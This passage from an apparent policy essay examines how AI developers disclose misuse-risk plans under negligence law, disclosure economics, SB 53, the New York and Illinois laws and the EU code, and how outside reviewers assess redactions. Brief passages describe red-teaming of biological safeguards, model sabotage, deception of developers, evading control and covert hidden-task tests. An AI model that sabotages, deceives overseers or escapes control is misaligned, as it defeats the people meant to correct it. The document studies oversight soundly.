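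Published practices also matter in negligence cases, where a court asks whether a defendant took reasonable care. If an attacker misuses a model and the victims sue the developer, they could compare its conduct with what it said it would do and with what its competitors published. In many US courts, a company's failure to follow its own policy can be evidence of negligence but does not prove it. A company might therefore worry that adopting an unusually strict policy gives future opponents a stricter standard to cite.

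A developer that keeps its plans private still faces legal risk. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in *Catastrophic Liability* in which a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Many other tugboats had none either, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo. Similarly, a developer can't assume that a weak safeguard is reasonable just because its competitors use the same one. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, could also influence courts.

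Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation can lower a developer's liability. In discussing nuclear power, they report that judges, lawyers and insurers told researchers that thorough governance records can significantly reduce an operator's legal exposure and improve its access to insurance and finance. Aviation authorities require detailed records of how companies develop and test software, which lets auditors check the work. Kierans and colleagues think AI developers could benefit in the same way from recording how they identify risks and why they accept particular trade-offs.

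This argument supports keeping records more than publishing them. A developer could show a private file to its insurer, or produce it in court as evidence of care, and get much of the legal benefit without telling the public anything. The comparison with nuclear power is also limited because the United States caps nuclear operators' liability, while AI developers have no equivalent cap. Good records could also hurt a company if they show that staff warned about a danger and managers ignored it.

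An unpublished plan could still be disclosed in a lawsuit, because US courts can order companies to hand over relevant internal documents. Keeping the plan private may prevent claims that the company misled the public, but it won't necessarily hide a bad decision from the victims of an attack. A company could avoid writing the plan down, but it would then have less evidence that it took reasonable care, and its engineers would have less to work from.

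Developers can make specific statements without promising perfection. A company might say that it aims to review serious alerts within 24 hours, met that target for 96% of them last year and will publish the figure again next year. Readers would learn more from this than from a statement that it reviews alerts "as appropriate", and an occasional delay would not make the statement false. The company would still have to measure its performance honestly and explain poor results.

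### Why silence may not count against a developer

Economic theory gives a reason to expect good developers to publish even without a legal duty. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal the quality of their products because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality.

Suppose three developers, Dogwood, Elm and Fir, offer models that differ only in their safeguards. Buyers would pay $100 for Dogwood's model, $50 for Elm's and $30 for Fir's if they knew how good each one's safeguards were. Buyers know these three values but not which value belongs to which model.

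If Dogwood, Elm and Fir all stay silent, buyers will pay the average of $60 for any of them. Dogwood can get $100 by publishing proof of its quality, so it does. Buyers now know that a silent developer must be Elm or Fir, and will pay only $40, the average of $50 and $30. Elm can get $50 by publishing, so it also publishes. Only Fir is left, so buyers can infer its quality from its silence and will pay $30 whether it publishes or not.

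The result depends on disclosure being free. Publishing a misuse-risk plan takes staff time and may help competitors or lead to lawsuits, so suppose these costs come to $30 for each sale. Dogwood would still publish, since it would keep $70 instead of $60. Elm would stay silent, since it would keep $20 by publishing but $40 if both it and Fir stayed silent. Buyers would then know which developer is best but could no longer tell the middle one from the worst.

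| Cost of disclosure per sale | Dogwood | Elm | Fir | What buyers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Publishes, keeps $100 | Publishes, keeps $50 | Gets $30 either way | The quality of all three |
| $30 | Publishes, keeps $70 | Silent, gets $40 | Silent, gets $40 | Only which is best |
| $65 | Silent, gets $60 | Silent, gets $60 | Silent, gets $60 | Nothing |

If publishing costs $65, even Dogwood stays silent, because publishing would leave it with $35. Silence then no longer indicates bad safeguards. Developers' actual costs are unknown and probably vary by document. Publishing a threshold does a company little commercial harm, while publishing a detailed account of a classifier could give away part of its advantage.

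Buyers must also be able to trust what developers publish. If they can't check the claims, Fir can copy Dogwood's report and charge $100 instead of $30. Once buyers realise this, they will stop paying more for a good report, and Dogwood will have no reason to write one. Penalties for lying can help, but if Fir has only a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $700 a sale to outweigh the $70 it gains. Confidential review by outsiders could make lies easier to catch. Reviewers may still disagree about how good a safeguard is, and a developer that hasn't tested its safeguards properly may not know how good they are.

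When buyers can't tell good safeguards from bad ones, developers also have less reason to pay for good ones. Dogwood could weaken its safeguards, save money and charge the same price until somebody noticed. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper about used cars. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California in the xAI case, argues that disclosure laws are the lightest regulation available for this kind of gap between what companies and customers know.

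Buyers may not care enough about misuse for the theory to work, even if they can check every claim. A law firm that uses a model to summarise contracts gains little from safeguards that stop a stranger from making a biological weapon. The victims of an attack would mostly be people who never bought the model. If buyers would pay $62 for Dogwood's model, $61 for Elm's and $60 for Fir's, Dogwood could gain only $1 over the $61 average by publishing. It would stay silent if disclosure cost more than that, however much the models differed in their danger to the public.

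Some companies in regulated industries worry about liability from the AI products they buy, according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. Such a company might demand evidence about cyber safeguards, especially if an attack on the model could expose its own customers' records. It would have less reason to ask about biological misuse, and it could get its answers through a private contract, without public disclosure.

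Developers' behaviour also suggests that market pressure is weak. Many safety frameworks appeared around the Seoul deadline, and several companies still publish none despite failing grades from the Future of Life Institute. The institute's experts counted non-disclosure against these companies, as buyers do in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, but the companies evidently did not lose enough business to make them publish.

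## What disclosure laws require and how redaction works

Market pressure has not led every developer to publish its plans, and several governments now require some disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require safety frameworks from January 2028. The European Union's rules for the most capable models have applied since August 2025. The American states rely mostly on publication, while the EU relies mostly on confidential reports to a regulator. All of these laws let developers remove sensitive details before publishing, but they differ in whether anyone outside the company sees the full text.

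### How SB 53 came about

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. He then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and based its principles on "trust but verify". The group found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development (Swift, 2025, *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*). It wanted greater transparency and independent assessment of models' potential harms.

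Newsom signed SB 53 that September. In its analysis, the California Legislature described the bill as a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047. SB 53 promotes transparency more than independent assessment. Large developers must describe their approach to using outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any.

### Who must comply, and for which risks

The law SB 53 (GovBuddy, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later rounds of training. If a developer used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations to build a model and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to improve it, the law would apply because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

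A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties related to misuse apply only to large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold must publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and any general restrictions, and must report serious incidents. It doesn't have to publish a framework or summarise its risk assessments.

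A rich company also falls outside the law if its models use too little computing power. A small model trained on biological data might be more useful for making a pathogen than a large chatbot, but its developer would have no duties under SB 53. Legislators conceded in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need more legislation. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. Mondaq reported in 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold, but that analysts expected about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

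SB 53 is about "catastrophic risk", which is narrower than misuse risk in some ways and broader in others. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
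- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is a rough version of NIST's idea of marginal risk.

This definition covers biological misuse more fully than hacking. It includes a model that gives a terrorist expert-level help with a pathogen. But it seems to leave out a model that helps a criminal write a computer virus if the criminal directs the work closely and launches the attack himself, because a human is supervising the conduct. Meta's published scenario, in which a model breaks into a company's network with no human help at any stage, would qualify if the damage were large enough. A developer could therefore comply with SB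 53 while publishing very little about ordinary criminals who use its model as a tool.

### What developers publish and what they file in confidence

A large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, five of which are central to misuse: the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the review of those safeguards before a release, the use of outside assessors, and the cybersecurity of unreleased model weights. The other five are technical standards, updates to the framework, incident response, internal governance, and risks from the company's own use of its models.

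The law doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. The California State Assembly noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Birch, the imaginary developer with the four-page report, could probably comply by writing one honest paragraph on each of the ten subjects.

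A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It may weaken its commitments as long as it gives a reason. Google DeepMind, for example, once listed the evidence it would monitor after a release, then replaced the list with a general phrase. A similar change would now require a public explanation if it counted as material.

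When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must also publish a transparency report. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the company took under its framework. A company can put all this in its system card. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment and can't be reversed, but SB 53 requires no additional disclosure for it.

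SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety framework and a summary of the model-specific plan. It doesn't expressly require threat profiles or an estimate of residual risk, and it requires almost no operating detail.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The public can't obtain these summaries through a public-records request. They concern dangers inside the company, such as a model getting around its controls, so officials will learn little from them about misuse by customers.

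### Incidents, false statements and penalties

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or injury caused by theft of model weights or loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

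Most misuse doesn't cause the kind of harm that developers must report under SB 53. A developer doesn't have to file a report if it catches a customer planning a biological attack and bans him before anyone is harmed, or if thieves steal a model's weights but nobody has died or been injured. NIST's draft guidance is broader and covers any verified incident of misuse. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymous and aggregated form.

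SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum equals 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the biggest. The penalty clause does not mention developers below the revenue threshold, although they have duties too.

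### Redaction step by step

Alder, the imaginary developer that publishes 60 pages, is drafting a system card that will also serve as its transparency report. In the draft, Alder reports that 12 of 200 simulated attackers got help with a known pathogen. It also discloses the technique those 12 used, the number of suspicious requests that leads to a suspension, and the firm that supplied examples for training the classifier. Finally, it reports that the testers had only half the time they asked for.

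Alder first needs a legal ground for each redaction. SB 53 permits redactions that are "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, to protect public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The table shows how Alder might apply these grounds, though a court could disagree.

| Detail in the draft | Possible ground | What Alder could publish |
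|---|---|---|
| 12 of 200 attackers succeeded | None, once Alder has fixed the weakness | The full result |
| The technique they used | Public safety | That one technique worked, and whether Alder has blocked it |
| Number of requests that leads to a suspension | Public safety | That a limit exists |
| Supplier of the training examples | Trade secret, if the name is valuable and Alder has protected it | That an outside firm supplied the examples |
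| Testers had half the time they wanted | None | The full statement |

A developer should also redact no more than necessary. Alder can redact the number of suspicious requests, for example, but not the whole paragraph about suspensions. However, SB 53 doesn't define "necessary", and it initially lets the developer decide what to redact.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets without weighing how much the public would benefit from knowing them.

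Alder must then describe and justify what it removed in the published document. It might write that it has left out the number of suspicious requests that triggers a suspension, because attackers could stay just below it. The law requires this only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". That limit makes sense when a precise notice would itself be dangerous, as Bostrom's work on information hazards suggests. In that case, Alder could refer to "a laboratory detail" without naming the step. But a company with nothing dangerous to hide could use the same limit to justify a vague notice.

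Finally, Alder must keep the removed information for five years. The law doesn't say when the five years begin. If they begin at publication, Alder could delete information in 2031 that it removed in 2026, even if people were still using the model.

Alder doesn't have to send the full text to anyone. The attorney general could demand it during an investigation or a lawsuit but would first need a reason to suspect a problem, which is hard to find when the relevant part of the document is missing. That reason would probably come from an employee's tip. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law and tell the attorney general. If Alder falsely claimed in its notice that it had cut the sentence about its testers to protect public safety, an employee who knew the real reason could report it, and the claim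 itself might be an unlawful misleading statement.

The transparency report only has to contain summaries, so Alder could simply leave out the sentence about its testers instead of redacting it. It would then have no redaction to explain and no removed text to keep, but the omission would be risky if it made the summary misleading.

The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of secrecy. Birch's vague four pages might contain no redactions, while Alder's detailed 60 pages contain a dozen. SB 53 requires developers to explain only their redactions. Schuett and colleagues had suggested that developers summarise what they will not share, which would also cover omissions.

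### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced most of the original with text close to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits the independent audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowers the fines.

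The remaining differences from California's law are small but could matter a great deal for disclosure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects, while SB 53 only requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Birch's ten short paragraphs might satisfy California's law but not New York's.

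New York is also creating an office, to be funded by large developers, within its Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules, and it may consider requiring developers to publish more or to send it their frameworks. It could therefore set a minimum level of detail without new legislation. SB 53 does not expressly give any California agency that power.

New York copied California's rule on redactions almost word for word. Its new office might use its rulemaking power to ask for unredacted frameworks, though the act doesn't mention this. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

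Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It covers the same ten subjects as New York's law, with the same grounds for redaction and the same penalties. Developers must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make companies easier to compare.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires yearly independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. From 2028, the auditor can read unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. State officials will receive the auditor's report only after the developer has redacted it.

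### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Because the act is general, independent experts wrote a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers safety and security in a separate chapter. The European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* describes this chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

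A company that follows the chapter gives the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, its full framework and a full report on each model. The company publishes summaries only if they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries can leave out material that, if published, would weaken the safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

California requires a large developer to publish its plan and justify anything it removes. A company that follows the EU's code needs to publish only if there is a reason to, so the public may see nothing if the company decides that confidential reports are enough.

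The code treats basic technical documentation similarly. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies provide it to the AI Office on request and to businesses that build on their models within 14 days, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. The code recommends but doesn't require publishing it.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can request documents, get access to models for testing, require corrective measures and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so the Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation.

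The EU has postponed some of its other rules, which cover "high-risk" uses of AI. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay doesn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Frameworks from January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
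| What the public sees | Framework; summaries of risk assessments | Framework "in detail"; the same summaries | Framework; machine-readable summaries; redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary |
| What only officials see | Summaries on internal use; incident reports | The same, and possibly more under future rules | Summaries on internal use; incident reports | Full framework and model reports; further material on request |
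| Grounds for removing details | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same | Effectiveness of safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
| Who routinely sees the removed text | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company, unless the new office asks | An independent auditor, from 2028 | The AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

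The two approaches complement each other for a company that operates in both the EU and California. If Birch follows the EU's code, the AI Office can compare Birch's published framework with the full version. But the AI Office isn't responsible for enforcing California's redaction rule, and California's attorney general doesn't receive the AI Office's copy.

### Practice in the first year

Companies have begun to write documents with these laws in mind, such as Anthropic's compliance framework. According to Mondaq, OpenAI released its "Frontier Governance Framework" on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and designed it to match all three states' rules. If developers write a single framework for all three states, New York's requirement for detail could also improve the disclosures Californians read, though the risk of a penalty still gives developers a reason to make modest promises.

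It is hard to tell whether SB 53 has made frameworks more specific. The Future of Life Institute's latest grades use evidence from only the law's first five months, and Stelling and colleagues' more detailed scores predate the law. Scoring the 2026 frameworks on the same criteria would be the most direct way to measure a change.

California's own reports won't establish whether companies have complied. They will cover incidents and employee complaints, and no official has to compile what companies publish or redact. The attorney general can investigate a company without announcing it, so a lack of lawsuits in the first year would be weak evidence of compliance.

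The Commission used its new powers within a month. By 26 August 2026, it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests were its first regulatory move under the AI Act and followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

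According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, the Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, how they follow up on the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Much of this is operating detail, which the Commission could request without first deciding how much was safe to publish.

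The AI Office may have too few specialists to make good use of the answers, even if they include unredacted plans. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. That is at most 1.3 people for each company that received a request, and those people have other work. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

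### Commitments that companies write for themselves

An obvious criticism of the state laws is that companies write the commitments they are held to. If Alder promises to halt a release when more than 5% of simulated attackers succeed, and then releases the model anyway, California can fine it. Cedar, which has almost no safeguards, could avoid the risk of such a fine by promising only to "consider" its test results. As long as Cedar described its weak approach honestly, it might never break the law. It could also redact the most revealing details, and no official would routinely check its reasons for doing so.

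Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also argues that transparency and verification may work too slowly to protect the public from an unexpected danger, so a federal law would have to let government experts plan for and respond to an imminent catastrophe. SB 53 can help officials learn about a danger, but it gives them no emergency power to stop a release.

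Supporters reply that the laws produce the evidence governments need to write stricter rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, develops the argument by describing an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices.

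Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in how the United States governs advanced AI. They think California still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors to the report have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser at OpenAI.

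They also say that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim, which overstates what SB 53 does as written. California can sue over a false statement, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspection of the evidence behind companies' claims.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. But SB 53 doesn't make any agency clearly responsible for that choice. The Office of Emergency Services can set up reporting channels and recognise equivalent federal rules on incidents. The attorney general could argue in court that a very thin framework doesn't comply, and a judge would then have to decide how much detail is enough. New York's new office can write a rule, so it may set the standard for both states.

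The argument that disclosure laws give legislators evidence is convincing when companies disclose comparable facts. If three developers publish the share of misuse attempts that got past their safeguards and a fourth redacts that figure as a trade secret, legislators learn that a company can publish it and stay in business. They could then require it from everyone. If all four write only that their safeguards are "robust", legislators have nothing to compare and the law has produced very little evidence.

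New York's office must recommend any needed updates to the state's law in annual reports starting in 2028, and the Illinois agency must do the same starting in 2029. California's Department of Technology only has to review the definitions of who and what the law covers.

Redacted text produces no evidence at all while it stays in a company's files. An official could change that without reading every document. Suppose a developer makes 40 redactions in a year, of which four have no proper justification. If an official picked ten at random and read the full text, the chance of finding at least one of the bad ones would be

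*1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70%*

A company that expected such a check would have good reason to redact carefully. But the check would not catch omissions, and the official would need enough expertise to judge whether a detail was really dangerous.

### Federal law and preemption

Congress could override the state laws by passing a federal law. President Trump has already directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned in April that the California and New York laws could be prime targets. The White House's legislative proposals also call for federal law to replace, or preempt, state law, including rules on AI development. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the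 administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress.

No federal disclosure law appears to have replaced the state laws by late 2026. The Daily Herald reported that when Pritzker signed SB 315 in July, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling. A federal law was then unlikely in the near term, according to Mondaq. In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues still wrote that California's experience could inform federal policy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, points to disagreements over definitions and scope and notes that such details have often held up legislation.

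The states have partly prepared for a federal law. California's Office of Emergency Services can recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and developers may then follow those instead. Illinois will accept federal rules as a substitute only if they also require independent audits. California's provision covers only incident reports, so a large developer would still have to publish its framework there and explain its redactions unless Congress overrode those duties.

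## How outsiders can review a plan that is not published

Under the three state laws, a company's redacted text stays in its own files until auditors start work in Illinois in 2028. Some companies already show unpublished material to outsiders voluntarily, under agreements that set what the outsiders can see, ask for and say in public.

| Reviewer | What it receives | Confidentiality terms | What it can demand | What the public learns |
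|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute | Models before release; sometimes details of safeguards | Agreement with the company | Nothing beyond the agreement | Occasional summaries |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Unredacted documents and other records | The developer's security and confidentiality rules | Whatever the audit reasonably requires | A high-level summary |
| Reviewer of an Anthropic Risk Report | The report, almost complete | Duty not to reveal confidential details | Little; Anthropic expects to answer some questions | The reviewer's own report |
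| Evaluator working inside Anthropic | Internal systems, but no customer data | Narrow redactions by Anthropic | Access that Anthropic has agreed to | Findings, and any objection to the redactions |
| Other developers | Selected flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Agreement among members | Nothing beyond the agreement | Very little |

### Government testing institutes

The US and UK governments both run institutes that test AI models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. That November, the two institutes released their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American institute, since renamed CAISI, signed testing agreements with three companies in 2026.

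In September 2025, OpenAI described one such test, in which the UK AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of the safeguards, a version of the model that didn't refuse harmful requests, and internal policy guidance. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI used them to improve its classifiers and enforcement. The public learned that the testers had found flaws and that OpenAI had fixed some of them, but not which jailbreaks had worked or how much risk remained.

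Government testers have an advantage over private reviewers because they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and of the people trying to build them. NIST's draft guidance would also send them the most sensitive details. But their agreements with companies are voluntary. An institute can't order a company to hand over its misuse-risk plan, and it can't stop a release. It also mostly tests models and safeguards, so it may find that a classifier is weak without learning why the company thought it was good enough.

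A company may be able to keep a bad result to itself. In February 2025 the American institute authorised Scale AI, a data-labelling company, to test models on its behalf. FedScoop reported that developers could take the tests and choose whether to share the results with the institutes. Those tests covered mathematics, reasoning and coding, but if developers had a similar choice over misuse tests, a missing result would be hard to interpret.

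### Audits in Illinois and California

The yearly audits in Illinois begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the state's law and assesses its internal controls, the procedures it uses to make sure it does what it promised. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety.

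The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, which can't depend on the result.

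The public will see much less than the auditor. Mondaq reports that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report and give state officials a copy of the report if they ask. The developer may redact that copy but must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, according to DLA Piper (2026). The state could therefore still seek the full report in a later investigation.

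Because Illinois limits the grounds for redaction, a compliance audit should check whether each redaction had a valid ground. That would be an improvement on California's law. But the audit can't make up for weak commitments, and Cedar, which promised only to "consider" its test results, would probably pass.

In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' risk controls, and certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct. Neither version required frontier developers to hire an auditor, but the bills could still help Illinois by producing auditors whom developers could hire. Federal legislators from both parties have also released a draft bill, which DLA Piper lists among the places where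 independent audits are under consideration.

### Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and sets out the threats, test results, safeguards and remaining risk, which is much of what this kind of review needs. The August 2026 report has chapters on known and novel chemical and biological weapons, with evidence on the availability of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, and on how Anthropic fixed them.

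Anthropic publishes a redacted version. It lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for redaction, but says the list isn't complete. It promises to mark every redaction and aims to justify each one briefly.

In a full external review, the reviewer receives the report with only the redactions Anthropic needs to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic says it would not remove something merely because it was sensitive or might leak. It asks the reviewer to publish an assessment within 30 days, covering the evidence, the reasoning and any disagreements. The reviewer also says whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they matter to the reviewer's disagreements. The reviewer can't reveal confidential information, such as a model's size or architecture, but can otherwise publish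 what it likes, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

These terms are generous, but they don't apply automatically to misuse. Anthropic must arrange a full review only if a report covers a model that has passed its threshold for automating AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the overall risk. A model could greatly help people make biological weapons without passing that threshold, and Anthropic could then heavily redact the biological chapter without having to arrange a full review.

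The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can fill this gap. Anthropic says on its policy page that since April 2026 the trust has had the power to request an external review and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. The trust had not requested a review when the August 2026 report came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

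That report gave the Trust good reasons to ask. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not covered contractors' chats for eleven months, and it redacted another incident. It had also changed its threshold for novel weapons from a model that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said its models might meet the first description but did not meet the second. An outside specialist who read the full report could say whether the redacted incident was serious and whether the new threshold was too lenient.

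Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap in its filters, which few outsiders could have discovered, but readers have only the company's own account of it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the Risk Reports because they increase transparency, but cautioned that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

### METR's review of a redacted report

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's reports, and the one from March 2026 shows how outsiders can review redactions. It covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Sabotage is a separate risk from misuse, but a reviewer could use the same method on a chapter about biological weapons.

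Anthropic gave METR a version of its sabotage risk report that included all five passages removed from the public version, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

METR then judged each of the five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR agreed that most of that text was intellectual property, and said that one passage contained none but was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have added "operational security". METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside.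 The redacted text had little influence on METR's own conclusions.

This gave the public an informed outsider's answer to whether the blacked-out text hid a serious danger, which readers couldn't have learned from the redacted report. METR had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's first report of this kind in October 2025, when it saw both versions and found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025).

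METR could also criticise the report. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it objected to several steps in the argument. It also published some things Anthropic had told it privately. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for signs that they rewarded a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic had also found flaws in its test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task without being noticed. The flaws probably made the model look more capable than it was, which slightly reassured METR, but they also made METR suspect that other experiments had undetected errors.

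The review was least informative about omissions. Anthropic had shared facts that appeared in neither version of its report, and METR did not assess whether the company should have included them. METR also dropped one of its objections after Anthropic explained something in private, so readers don't know what resolved the objection.

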